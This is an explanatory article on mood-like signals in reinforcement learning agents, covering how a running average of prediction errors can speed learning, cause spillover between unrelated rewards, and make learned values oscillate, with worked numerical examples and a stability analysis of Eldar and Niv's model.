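# Mood-like signals in reinforcement learning agents and the stability of their goals

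## What a mood-like signal is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Suppose an agent has unusually good luck at a card game in the morning, then starts an unrelated job in the afternoon, choosing among suppliers of printer paper. If the agent has something like a mood, the morning's luck might affect how highly it comes to value the suppliers, whereas the luck would make no difference to those values in a textbook agent that keeps separate estimates for the two tasks.

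In people, the mood caused by one event sometimes affects how they value unrelated rewards. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, compared how volunteers valued slot machines they played before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Volunteers learned about one set of machines, won or lost $7 on the wheel, which was unrelated to the machines, and then learned about a second set with similar odds. At the end they chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who had reported high emotional instability, those who won the draw preferred the second set, and those who lost preferred the first.

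### Reward, learned value and prediction error

The number that an agent receives after an action is its reward, and the purpose of training is to make the total reward as large as possible. Rewards vary, though, and often come late, so the agent also keeps learned values. A learned value is the agent's own estimate of the future reward that follows from a state (the situation it is in) or from an action. The simplest rule for updating one is

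v ← v + η(r − v)

where v is the learned value, r is the reward that has just arrived, and η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error: what the agent got, minus what it expected.

If η = 0.5 and the learned value of a new paper supplier starts at 0, a first order with a reward of 10 produces a prediction error of 10 and raises the value to 5. A second order with the same reward produces an error of only 5 and raises the value to 7.5. If the third order brings a reward of 4, the error is −3.5 and the value falls to 5.75. The third reward is better than nothing but still a disappointment, because the agent expected 7.5.

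Many tasks run over a sequence of steps, and there the prediction error has to include the value of what comes next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the learned value of the state the agent has just left, V(s′) is the learned value of the state it has reached, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for a little less. Textbooks call δ the temporal-difference error. When a chess program loses its queen by mistake, it receives no reward at that moment, but the value of its position drops sharply. This makes δ negative immediately, so the program can learn from the mistake before the game ends.

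A related quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state. If two actions are worth 8 and 4 on average, and the agent picks each of them half the time, its average behaviour is worth 6 and the advantages are +2 and −2. On a single occasion, the advantage and the prediction error can have opposite signs. If the better action happens to yield only 3, the prediction error is −3 although the advantage is still +2. Over many tries the luck cancels, and the average prediction error after an action equals its advantage, provided that the agent estimates the state's value correctly. In the card game, a signal built from true advantages would therefore rise with good play but not with good cards. But an agent rarely knows the true advantages and has to estimate them, usually from prediction errors, which are affected by luck.

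Many agents use an actor-critic design, in which an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates the values. After each action, the critic's prediction error is used to correct its estimate and to make the actor more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than expected and less likely to repeat one that turned out worse. The critic's scores therefore shape behaviour only through training. The critic may be disposed to score some outcome very highly while the actor does nothing to bring it about. Similarly, an addictive drug would strongly activate most people's reward circuits, but most people who have never taken it have no plan to.

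### A definition

In *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022), Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv build on three properties of mood that carry over well to machines. First, mood integrates over time, so one event changes it a little and a run of events changes it a lot. Second, mood has no particular object, whereas anger can be directed at a neighbour. Third, mood depends on context, so the same outcome can raise or lower it according to what the person expected and what the alternatives were.

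A single running average has all three properties:

m ← m + η_m(δ − m)

Here m is the mood signal and η_m is its own learning rate, which is small. With η_m = 0.1, the three prediction errors from the paper supplier (10, 5 and −3.5) move m from 0 to 1, then to 1.4, then back to 0.91. The signal is still positive even though the last order was a disappointment. Since m does not record where the errors came from, three hands of cards with the same errors would have left it at the same level. The formula keeps the same form if an advantage replaces δ.

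As described so far, m need not change how an agent behaves. It matters for the stability of the agent's values when it feeds back into learning or choice. It can change perceived reward, which is the reward the agent registers after the mood signal has altered it. It can also change which actions the agent chooses, for instance by making the agent bolder after a run of good outcomes. A mood signal, then, is one slowly changing number that sums up recent prediction errors or advantages across many situations and affects later processing.

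Biologists have defined mood by what it does, leaving its causes open. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) treats moods as fluctuating dispositions to make positive and negative evaluations. This definition also allows a mood to be more than one number. In the paper's model of an animal deciding whether to approach or withdraw, optimal choices need two dimensions, called expectation and preparedness. The one-number definition is narrower in both respects, but it gives a signal that anyone can compute from an agent's records.

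### Hard cases

Several familiar things look like mood signals, and sorting them shows which parts of the definition do the work.

The closest concept to a mood-like signal is a brief emotion. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) proposes that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal-difference error. Joy goes with a situation that has just become better than expected, distress with one that has just become worse, and fear with an imagined drop in value. Broekens ties emotion to events, so he explicitly leaves out longer-lasting states such as mood and depression. A single prediction error isn't a mood signal either, because it concerns one event and integrates nothing, but a mood signal can be built by averaging many of these errors. Broekens suggests that rumination causes real distress because each imagined setback triggers the same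 error calculation as an actual one. If so, an agent that plans by imagining futures could lower its own mood signal without anything bad having happened to it, as long as the average includes imagined errors as well as real ones.

An average-reward estimate is harder to exclude. Some working algorithms keep a running average of all recent rewards and subtract it from each new one as a baseline. This average integrates over time, has no particular object and affects learning, but it does not depend on what the agent expects. An agent that earns exactly 10 at every step has an average reward of 10 but, once it has learned to expect this, a mood signal of zero. Human happiness behaves like the mood signal. In laboratory work that Eldar and colleagues review, momentary happiness tracked whether things were going better than expected, and cumulative earnings did not explain it. A smartphone version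 with 18,420 participants gave the same result. The average also tends to affect learning in the opposite way from mood. Subtracting a baseline of 10 makes a reward of 12 count as only 2, whereas a good mood makes 12 look like more than 12. A fast running average minus a slow one would be a mood signal if it influenced learning, because it is positive while rewards are rising and fades when they level off.

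Despite its name, momentum in an optimizer is not ordinarily a mood-like signal. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and with momentum each adjustment includes a fading share of earlier ones, which tends to keep the weights moving in the same direction. This is integration over time, and it affects learning. But an ordinary optimizer stores a separate momentum for every weight, perhaps billions of them, and none of these values represents a scale from bad to good. A series of pleasant surprises and a series of unpleasant ones can both produce a large momentum. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because when tasks share weights, momentum from one can affect learning on another for a few steps. Chelu and Precup (2025) work near this boundary by building a mood-like mechanism, modelled as momentum, into the policy updates of an actor-critic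 agent (the policy is the actor's rule for choosing actions). By the definition above, momentum of that kind becomes a mood signal to the extent that successes in one situation carry over to others.

Most agents have an exploration setting, a number that fixes how often they try unfamiliar actions instead of the one that currently looks best. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, give an actor-critic agent three such global numbers. One multiplies the temporal-difference error, one sets the drive to explore, and one sets how heavily threats weigh. Changing them shifts the agent between impulsive pursuit of reward and cautious avoidance of hazards without changing its weights. Another version of the work, *Mood Swings*, calls the range of settings a "computational mood" and places it entirely outside the network. Like a mood, these numbers affect everything the agent does. They would count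 as a mood signal if the agent's own recent prediction errors drove them, but they are just settings if an engineer chooses them or they follow a schedule.

Similarly, a fixed optimistic temperament is not a mood-like signal because it does not change, even though it may raise every evaluation. Models of human mood already distinguish temperament from mood. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) uses an equation for a person's mood that has a constant baseline term and separate, fading sums of past feedback and past expectations. Only the fading sums correspond to a mood signal.

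Temperament can also arise from learning itself. Eldar and colleagues point out that an agent which learns more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones ends up with lasting, overly optimistic expectations. Suppose outcomes of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the learning rate is 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. The learned value v settles around the point where upward and downward updates balance, 0.2(1 − v) = 0.1(1 + v), which gives v = 1/3. The true average is 0, so the average prediction error is −1/3, and a mood signal fed by those errors would hover around −1/3 as well. The same agent can therefore have optimistic values and a low mood signal indefinitely.

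### Drift, spillover, exploitability and goal stability

Someone who says that an agent's values have changed could mean its reward, its learned values or its behaviour. The reward comes from outside the agent and changes when, for example, a supplier raises its prices. The learned values are the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. A mood signal does not change the true reward. If it alters the reward the agent perceives, the learned values change and behaviour may change as a result. If it acts only on choice, behaviour can change while the learned values stay the same.

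Drift occurs when learned values move away from the true rewards even though those rewards have not changed. Suppose an agent has learned that a supplier gives an average reward of 5, and a good mood then inflates each reward it perceives by 30%. If the mood lasts, the learned value rises towards 6.5. The estimates of any agent with a constant learning rate also fluctuate by chance, so a fair test for drift compares the agent with an otherwise identical one that has no mood signal.

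Spillover is a change in the value assigned to one thing caused by unrelated outcomes, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Generalization, or carrying a lesson from one thing to another, is most of what makes learning useful. For example, good weather can ripen every tree in an orchard together, so an animal that finds fruit on one tree is right to expect more from the next. Spillover is the harmful form of overgeneralization, in which no such connection exists.

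Exploitability is how much another party can change an agent's choices by timing or arranging outcomes, relative to the effort or money this takes. A paper supplier that knew about the card game could time its samples to arrive just after a winning streak, without having to lower its price or lie.

An agent's goals are stable if it keeps pursuing the same things, in the same order of priority, while its instructions and true rewards stay the same. Stable learned values don't guarantee this, and goals can remain stable even when those values drift. Suppose supplier A is worth 5 and supplier B is worth 4. If a mood inflates both values by 30%, they become 6.5 and 5.2, and the agent still prefers A. If the agent learned about A in a neutral mood and about B in a good one, it values them at 5 and 5.2 and picks the wrong supplier. Inflating both values equally can also matter if the agent has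 been told to buy nothing worth less than 6, because A now wrongly meets that threshold. But an agent that buys from B by mistake is still trying to get good paper cheaply. Its goals would have become unstable if luck at cards led it to put the card game ahead of the purchasing it was told to do first.

### Why the question arises for AI

Prominent AI researchers have begun to wonder whether their systems lack something like emotion. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and SSI, what the machine-learning analogy for emotions would be. Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing". A value function is the part of an agent that supplies learned values. He added that there was no great analogy, because value functions did not play a prominent role in current practice. He had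 in mind a patient who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

A value function assigns a separate value to each state, so it is not a mood signal. Sutskever next suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded, which is closer to a mood signal. A simple case of this would be a single number that shifts many values at once. He also thought that emotions serve people well across many situations because they are simple, but that they lead to mistakes. His example, which he admitted was debatable, was hunger in a world of abundant food. He made these remarks in conversation and offered no model or experiment to support them.

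Chelu and Precup have already built agents with such signals, as have Fumarola and Ruan. Some of this work draws on a theory of human mood that researchers are still testing. APS's *Mood-As-Momentum* (2026), a symposium at the Association for Psychological Science's convention in Barcelona, announced results from a four-week experiment that used mobile devices and portable brain and heart recordings to follow people's learning and moods in daily life.

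Whether any of these agents would feel anything is a separate dispute. In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) argues that the positive or negative quality of experience is prediction error measured against a goal, and that training modern AI systems therefore already produces experience. Researchers can measure drift and spillover in an agent's values and choices whether or not Berg is right. Even on Berg's account, the mood signal would be an unreliable guide to feeling. Berg holds that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is in a bad state because the penalty thwarts its goal, but the ordinary prediction error is close to zero, so the mood signal would barely move.

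## How a mood signal can speed up learning

A mood signal makes an agent register rewards as larger or smaller than the ones it received. The usual argument for this distortion is that rewards in the natural world often rise and fall together, or keep moving in one direction for a while, and an agent that learns about each source of reward separately is slow to catch up. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood partly compensates for this delay.

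### When many rewards change at once

The main example is an animal that feeds from fruit trees. A textbook agent learns a separate value for each tree and updates that value only when it visits the tree. This works well if each tree's yield varies independently. But more rain or sunshine can make all the trees more fruitful at once, and the agent then has to discover the improvement separately at each one. An animal with moods can learn faster. Its first few pleasant surprises improve its mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations for the next trees rise more quickly.

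Eldar and colleagues express this as two updates:

m ← m + η_m((r − v) − m)

v ← v + η(r + km − v)

The first line is the running average of prediction errors from the definition of a mood signal. Here r is the reward from the tree just visited and v is that tree's value, while all the trees in the orchard share one mood, m. The constant k sets how strongly mood affects perceived reward, which is r + km. Both lines use the value and mood from before the visit. If k = 0, the second line is the ordinary learning rule.

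Suppose ten trees have always given 10 fruits each, and a warm spell raises all of them to 14. The animal visits them in turn, with η = 0.5, η_m = 0.2 and k = 1. Without a mood signal, its estimate for every tree rises from 10 to 12 on the first round. With a mood signal, its estimate for the first tree also rises to 12, but the surprise raises m to 0.8, so the second tree's 14 fruits count as 14.8 and the estimate for that tree rises to 12.4. By the tenth tree, m is about 3.5 and the estimate rises to 13.7. After the round, the animal with moods underestimates the trees by 0.9 fruits on average, compared with 2 for the ordinary learner.

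The animal is still in a good mood when it returns to the first tree on the second round, so its estimate of that tree's value jumps from 12 to 14.8, past the true 14. By the end of the round, its estimates are 0.7 too high on average, while the ordinary learner's are 1 too low. The animal with moods is still more accurate, but if mood affected perceived reward much more strongly, this overshooting could grow into lasting swings.

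### What an ideal learner would do

Eldar and colleagues justify these updates by comparing them with the best possible learner in three simple worlds. In each world, a tree has an average yield that the animal cannot see, and each visit gives that average plus random noise. The best possible learner is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. If all the randomness follows bell curves, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

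In the simplest world, each tree's true average wanders by small random steps that have nothing to do with the other trees. The filter keeps an estimate v and a number p, the variance of its likely error. Before each visit the true average may have moved, so the filter adds q, the variance of one random step, to p. It then sees the reward r and updates its estimate:

v ← v + η(r − v), where η = (p + q) / (p + q + σ²)

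Here σ² is the variance of the noise in a single reward. This is the ordinary learning rule, but the learning rate now has a justification, which is that the filter should give more weight to a new reward when its estimate is uncertain and less when rewards are noisy. After the visit, the uncertainty shrinks to (1 − η)(p + q). With q = 1 and σ² = 2, p settles at 1 and η at 0.5. Mood has no role here because events at one tree carry no information about any other.

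In the second world, a random shock at each step shifts the averages of many trees by the same amount. If the animal has underestimated one tree, it has probably underestimated the others too, so the ideal learner also updates trees it has not visited. When the reward r from tree A differs from its learned value v_A, the update for tree B is

v_B ← v_B + c/(P + σ²) × (r − v_A)

where P is the uncertainty about tree A just before the visit and c is the covariance between the errors in the two estimates, which measures how far they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose P = 4, c = 3 and σ² = 4. A surprise of +8 at tree A should then raise A's value by 4 and B's by 3.

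To do this exactly, an animal with 100 trees would need to track 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. It would also need to know which trees share which influences, since trees in the same valley may have more in common than trees on opposite sides of a hill. A mood signal replaces this with one running average and the assumption that places close together in space or time have changed in similar ways.

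The approximation is crude because it raises a tree's value only when the animal gets there, whereas the ideal learner raises it immediately. It also doesn't track which trees the animal has already re-evaluated, which is why the first tree in the example received a second, unnecessary boost.

### When a change predicts more change

The third world has trends. If fruit has been getting more plentiful for several days, spring may be coming, and tomorrow will probably be better still. An ordinary learner's estimate lags behind because each update moves it only part of the way towards a target that keeps changing.

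Let u be the true average yield of a tree and w its momentum, meaning the amount by which u tends to change from one day to the next. Both are hidden. Each day u moves by w plus some noise, w itself wanders slowly, and the animal sees only a reward r, which is u plus more noise. The filter uses v as its estimate of u and m as its estimate of w, and it works in three steps:

1. Before the reward arrives, it predicts v + m, which is yesterday's average plus the trend.
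2. It compares the reward with this prediction and gets a surprise of r − v − m.
3. It corrects both estimates by a fraction of the surprise: v ← v + m + η(r − v − m) and m ← m + η_m(r − v − m).

The update for m is already identical to the mood update from the orchard. The update for v looks different, but it has the same form once the terms are collected:

v ← v + η(r + km − v), where k = (1 − η)/η

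An agent can therefore follow a trend with the ordinary learning rule if it adds km to each reward. This bonus makes a statistical forecast look like an overly optimistic view of reward. The formula also determines k, which Eldar and colleagues leave as an adjustable scaling factor. A fast learner with η = 0.5 should use k = 1, and a slow one with η = 0.1 should use k = 9, because only a tenth of any bonus reaches its learned values.

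Suppose a tree's yield rises by exactly one fruit a day, and η = 0.5. The ordinary learner's value is one fruit too low after each visit, so it expects two fruits too few the next day. For the learner with k = 1, the mood signal settles at 1, the learned value after each visit matches that day's yield, and v + m predicts the next day's yield exactly. The daily error in its perceived reward is just large enough to keep its learned value accurate. If yields are falling because winter is coming, a negative mood lowers expectations just as quickly, and the animal can switch to another plan, such as hibernation, before the food runs out.

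However, this derivation supports something slightly different from a mood, because an ideal learner facing one tree with a trend would keep a momentum estimate for that tree alone. Pooling estimates from different trees into a single number makes sense only if the trees tend to share their trends, as they would in spring.

### Mood as a running total of advantages

Bennett, Davidson and Niv derive a benefit from mood in another way. Eldar and colleagues are concerned with estimating values, whereas Bennett and his co-authors are concerned with improving the agent's rule for choosing actions. In their Integrated Advantage model, mood is a leaky sum of advantages:

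m ← λm + A

A is the advantage of the latest action, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old advantages fade. They argue that an agent can use this sum to imitate momentum in optimization and so learn good actions faster in complex or noisy environments.

Boris Polyak introduced this kind of momentum in 1964. The optimizer follows a fading sum of its adjustments:

u ← βu + g

θ ← θ + αu

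Here θ is the program's settings, such as a neural network's weights, g is the adjustment calculated from the latest data, u is the fading sum (not the tree's yield), β is the share of the old sum kept at each step, and α is the step size. If β = 0.9 and every adjustment is +1, u builds up to 10. If the adjustments alternate between +1 and −1, u swings between about +0.5 and −0.5. Learning therefore speeds up when the adjustments are consistent, while noise largely cancels out.

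Each adjustment to an actor is the advantage of the action just taken multiplied by the direction in which the settings would have to move to make that action more likely. Real momentum sums these products, keeping a separate total for each setting. The mood version sums only the advantages and multiplies the total by the latest direction. The two are nearly the same if the agent has recently taken similar actions in similar situations. If its recent activity has been varied, the mood version can push it towards an action that had nothing to do with the earlier successes.

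Whether this speeds up learning also depends on how the actor learns. Under the standard policy-gradient rule, making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its good mood adds 3 to the advantage of whichever one it takes. The mood pushes it towards one action half the time and towards the other half the time, so the average update is the same as without the mood. The average is also unchanged when the agent takes one action more often, because the rule makes larger adjustments after rarer actions.

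Some simpler rules raise only the score of the action taken. An action that the agent chooses 80% of the time then gets 80% of the mood's bonuses, so a good mood strengthens existing habits. This speeds up learning if the habits are good but entrenches bad ones. People may work in a similar way. Eldar and colleagues review experiments in which a positive emotional state reinforced a person's current mode of thought and a negative one inhibited it.

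The Integrated Advantage model also explains several facts about human mood that a simple prediction-error model does not, including regret over unchosen options. Suppose a person picks one of two envelopes at random, expects to find 5 dollars in it, finds 5 dollars, and then learns that the other envelope held 20. The prediction error is zero. But picking at random would have earned 12.50 on average, so the choice had an advantage of −7.50 and the person's mood should fall.

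People also tend to feel worse about a misfortune if it follows an unusual choice. Suppose that one day the direct route home is worth 10 to a driver and the detour is worth 0. A driver who takes the direct route 90% of the time has an average of 9, so taking the detour has an advantage of −9. For a driver who takes the detour 90% of the time, the average is 1 and the advantage is only −1. If both drivers expected the same from the detour, their prediction errors would be identical. If people normally do nothing, the same reasoning could explain why they often regret a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act.

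Prediction errors could still be the basis of mood, since a more elaborate model could reproduce the regret by adding a separate prediction error for each unchosen option. The advantage explains all of these cases more simply, with one quantity, but an agent can compute it only if it has some idea of what its other actions would have brought.

### Why animals might have evolved moods

Biologists have mostly asked how moods help animals decide what to do, and have paid less attention to how they affect learned values. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, treat emotions as detectors. A rustle in the leaves may be a predator or the wind, and the animal needs a threshold for when to run. Running is worthwhile if

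(probability of a predator) × (cost of staying when there is one) > (probability of no predator) × (cost of running for nothing)

If staying near a predator does 100 times as much harm as running from a false alarm, an animal should run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds about 1%. Suppose a certain rustle is five times as likely when a predator is nearby as when there is only wind. In a safe area, where a predator is nearby one time in a thousand, the rustle raises the probability to only 0.5%, and the animal should keep eating. In an area where a predator is nearby one time in a hundred, the same rustle raises it to nearly 5%, and the animal should run.

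An animal has to learn from experience which kind of area it is in. Nettle and Bateson compare two designs. One returns to fixed thresholds for detecting punishments and rewards after every episode. The other has moods, so each punishment or reward lowers the threshold for detecting more of the same. The second design is better if conditions persist, because an area full of predators today will probably be full of them tomorrow.

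An animal's own condition also tends to persist, which gives it another reason to have moods. An animal that is lame today will probably be lame tomorrow, and failing to notice a predator is more dangerous for it than for a healthy animal. Mood could therefore be useful even if nothing in the outside world persisted. When both persist, the two reasons can reinforce each other. A day with little food suggests that food will be scarce tomorrow, and it also leaves the animal less able to go without.

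Nettle and Bateson expect moods to help most when conditions are moderately persistent. Carrying a mood over is pointless if today's conditions don't predict tomorrow's. It is also unnecessary if conditions almost never change, because the animal can set its thresholds once and keep them for life.

Trimmer and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a more detailed model of a single decision. An animal meets another creature, which is either predator or prey, and gathers evidence until the total crosses one of two boundaries. It approaches at one boundary and withdraws at the other. Psychologists call this a drift diffusion model, where "drift" means the average direction of the evidence, not drift in learned values. Moving the boundaries farther from the starting point makes decisions slower but more accurate. The best positions depend on how likely each kind of creature is and how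 harmful delay would be, since prey can escape and predators can attack.

The model's moods have two dimensions because two numbers are enough to set its two boundaries. Good recent experiences can bring the approach boundary closer, and signs that speed will matter can bring both boundaries closer. Such moods are provably sufficient for optimal decisions within the model. The model leaves out harmless creatures that are not food, and the energy and attention needed to stay alert.

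These accounts differ from mood as momentum in how long a good mood should last. For Nettle and Bateson, an animal that keeps receiving rewards should stay in a positive mood because its surroundings are still rich, whereas Eldar and colleagues hold that the mood should fade once the animal expects the rewards. Human happiness seems to fit the second view better, since it tends to return to its baseline even after people win the lottery. But an animal may well need both kinds of information. Its learned values can track how good its surroundings are, while its mood tracks whether they are getting better.

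The evidence that moods evolved because they were useful is indirect. Nettle and Bateson point out that many animals appear to have moods, with similar underlying mechanisms across species. They also cite findings that people who are unusually unlikely to become anxious have a higher long-term risk of death. These findings suggest that a low threshold for danger can be valuable, but they concern lasting temperament, so they don't show that the threshold should move with recent experience. Eldar and colleagues argue that moods must have conferred a significant advantage because they are so common and influential. But a trait can also spread as a side effect of something else, so this argument is weaker than the mathematical one, which at least specifies when a mood signal helps.

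### When rewards have nothing in common

Those conditions are easy to break. Suppose that, with the same settings, only the first of the ten trees improves from 10 to 14 fruits, because a neighbouring trunk has fallen and let in more light. The first tree's value rises to 12, as it would without a mood signal. The second tree gives its usual 10 fruits, which count as 10.8, so its value rises to 10.4. The third tree's value rises to about 10.3. By the end of the round, the animal overvalues the nine unchanged trees and has not learned about the first tree's improvement any faster.

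Luck can have the same effect on a single tree. Suppose the tree's true average never changes but its yield varies randomly from visit to visit, with a standard deviation of 2 fruits. The ordinary learner's value is typically off by about 1.15 fruits. The mood signal raises the typical error to about 1.31 because the agent treats each lucky or unlucky run as the start of a trend. Eldar and colleagues acknowledge that moods can lead to too much optimism or pessimism when the agent infers momentum that doesn't exist.

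They nevertheless suspect that rewards in nature are usually connected, since success in gaining skills, resources, status and mates can be closely correlated. This is plausible, but they give only examples and do not measure how strong the connections are. Some influences on mood clearly have no such connection. Sunshine and sports results affect people's moods, and positive moods increase risk-taking in real financial markets, although a football result carries no information about most shares.

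The ideal learner avoids this mistake because the covariance c is zero for unrelated rewards, so a surprise about one leaves the estimated value of the other unchanged. A single mood number has no such term, so it helps an agent only if k matches how closely the agent's rewards are connected. For rewards with no shared causes or trends, k should be zero.

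## How a mood signal can stop learned values from settling

A strong enough mood signal can mislead an agent even if it has only one source of reward and that reward never changes. Eldar and Niv show this with a model in which an agent receives a reward of exactly 10 every time, but its learned value never settles at 10.

### The model

The model consists of five rules, which the agent applies after every reward:

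perceived reward = r × f^m

δ = perceived reward − v

v ← v + η_v δ

h ← h + η_h(δ − h)

m = tanh h

The second and third rules apply ordinary learning to perceived reward, and the fourth computes h, the running average of prediction errors. The fifth uses tanh to convert h into a mood signal between −1 and 1. Tanh barely changes small numbers but levels off for large ones, so an average error of 0.5 gives a mood of 0.46, an average of 2 gives 0.96, and anything above 3 gives almost 1.

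The mood bias f sets how strongly mood changes perceived reward. If f = 1.5, the agent perceives a reward of 10 as 15 in its best possible mood and as about 6.7 in its worst. If f = 1, mood has no effect.

Any f above 1 creates positive feedback, because a pleasant surprise improves the agent's mood, which makes the next reward look larger. An f between 0 and 1 creates negative feedback, in which a good mood makes rewards look smaller. Eldar and Niv give the example of finding a dime right after winning the lottery, when ten cents may seem like nothing. Both kinds of feedback are plausible in people. In their wheel-of-fortune experiment, Eldar and Niv found evidence of positive feedback, but only in people with unstable moods.

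### One cycle

Suppose each order from a paper supplier brings a reward of exactly 10. The agent starts with a learned value of 0 and a neutral mood, both learning rates are 0.1, and f = 1.5. Working through the five rules gives these values:

| Orders so far | Learned value | Mood signal | Perceived reward of the next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 10.1 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 14.5 | 0.88 | 14.3 |
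| 42 | 13.6 | −0.05 | 9.8 |
| 51 | 9.7 | −0.99 | 6.7 |
| 71 | 7.2 | −0.76 | 7.4 |
| 79 | 7.9 | 0.16 | 10.7 |
| 106 | 14.2 | 0.84 | 14.0 |

The first order is a pleasant surprise because the agent expected no reward. Its mood improves so quickly that it perceives the fourth order as worth almost 15. The learned value passes the true value of 10 after 11 orders, but the pleasant surprises continue because the agent compares an expectation of 10 with a perceived reward of 15.

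By the 35th order, the learned value has caught up with the inflated rewards. Without more surprises to sustain it, the good mood fades, and the same orders start to fall short of what the agent has learned to expect. These disappointments push the mood down further. The mood is neutral after 42 orders, and four orders later the agent perceives a reward of 10 as less than 7.

The bad mood then deflates the rewards, and the learned value falls past 10 to about 7.2. Once expectations are this low, the disappointments stop, the mood recovers a little, and the orders begin to look better than expected. After 79 orders the agent is in a good mood again. The learned value keeps swinging between about 7 and 14, and each full cycle takes about 70 orders. An ordinary learner would have been within 1% of the true value after 44 orders.

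Eldar and colleagues describe this as a contest between habituation, in which the agent reacts less to outcomes as it learns to predict them, and sensitization, in which mood makes it react more. The cycle continues if sensitization is strong enough.

### When the values settle

The agent can come to rest at only one point. The learned value stops changing only if the prediction error is zero, and the running average then stops changing only if that average is also zero. The mood is then neutral, so perceived reward equals r and v = r. The correct value is therefore always a possible resting point, but whether the agent settles there depends on whether it returns after a small disturbance.

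Let x = v − r be the error in the learned value. Close to the resting point, tanh h is almost equal to h, and f^h is almost equal to 1 + h ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm. The prediction error is then approximately (r ln f)h − x, and the two updates become

change in h = η_h(r ln f − 1)h − η_h x

change in v = η_v(r ln f)h − η_v x

The four coefficients on the right form a grid of numbers called the Jacobian, and two quantities calculated from it determine what happens to a small disturbance. The trace is the sum of the coefficients on the main diagonal:

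trace = η_h(r ln f − 1) − η_v

The determinant is the product of the coefficients on that diagonal minus the product of the other two. Most of the terms cancel:

determinant = η_h η_v

The determinant is always positive, which rules out the case where some disturbances shrink while others grow. The sign of the trace then settles the matter. If the trace is negative, disturbances die out, and if it is positive, they grow. It is positive when

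f > e^((1 + η_v/η_h)/r)

The trace reflects whether mood builds up faster than learning can correct for it. If it does, the learned values fail to settle. When h rises by a small amount, perceived reward rises by r ln f times that amount and feeds back into h, while h also fades by its usual fraction. If r ln f is greater than 1, mood sustains itself unless the learned value catches up quickly enough to stop it.

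If f is below 1, ln f is negative and the trace is even lower than without a mood bias, so negative feedback dampens swings. It can also slow learning, because each pleasant surprise makes the next reward look smaller. With r = 10, both rates at 0.1 and f = 0.8, the last part of the approach to the true value takes about four times as long as it does for an ordinary learner. With the same settings, a very strong negative bias, with f below about 0.16, overcorrects, and perceived reward starts to jump up and down from one order to the next.

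### Larger rewards and slower learning

The threshold varies widely with the agent's settings. The last column below gives the cycle length at the threshold, 2π/√(η_v η_h) steps.

| Reward r | Value learning rate η_v | Mood learning rate η_h | Threshold for f | Steps per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 63 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.39 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.12 | 199 |
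| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 199 |

Larger rewards make the agent much less stable. The first three rows could describe the same contract in different units. If an order is worth one dollar and the agent counts in dollars, it can tolerate a mood that multiplies rewards by up to 7.39, but if it counts in cents, the limit is 1.02.

This result is strange because Eldar and Niv made the effect of mood multiplicative so that it would not depend on the scale of rewards. A 20% boost is proportionally the same whatever the unit. But h is an average of raw prediction errors, which are a hundred times larger in cents than in dollars and so push mood to its limits more easily. Dividing each error by a typical reward before it enters h would remove the problem, and many working algorithms already rescale rewards for other reasons.

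The dependence on scale also makes it hard to judge from a fitted f whether someone's values would cycle. Among the volunteers whose choices suggested positive feedback, the average f was 2.1. That is far above the threshold when r = 10 and the learning rates are equal, but below it when r = 1, where the threshold is at least e (about 2.72) whatever the learning rates are. Eldar and Niv found similar oscillations in simulations that used parameters inferred from their participants, but this finding depends on the size of the simulated rewards as well as on the participants' moods.

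Slow value learning also makes the agent less stable, because expectations take longer to catch up with inflated rewards. Slow moods make it more stable. *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (2018), a review of brain disorders as changes in the behaviour of neural networks, cites Eldar and Niv's loop as a possible source of limit cycles, which are self-sustaining oscillations that a system returns to after a disturbance. It suggests that a cycle can arise if expectations affect mood more slowly than mood affects expectations. In Eldar and Niv's equations, however, making mood ten times slower raises the threshold from 1.22 to 3.00, so a cycle is harder to start.

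The values settle with any pair of learning rates if f is below e^(1/r), because η_v/η_h is never negative. This lowest possible threshold, about 1.11 for a reward of 10, may be the most useful number for a designer.

### What the simulations show

Eldar and Niv ran the model for 500 steps with r = 10, both learning rates at 0.1, and the learned value v and the mood m starting at 0. With f = 1, the learned value quickly reached 10 and the mood returned to neutral. With f = 1.2, both oscillated, and Eldar and Niv report that the values did not converge.

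In the second case, the exact threshold is e^0.2, or about 1.221, which rounds to 1.2. This formula treats learning as continuous. An agent that learns in separate steps has a slightly lower threshold, where r ln f = 1 + η_v/η_h − η_v, which here gives an f of about 1.209. If the simulation used an f of exactly 1.2, just below both thresholds, the oscillations would shrink by about a fifth in each cycle and eventually die out. This does not affect the main result, because a slightly higher f makes them permanent.

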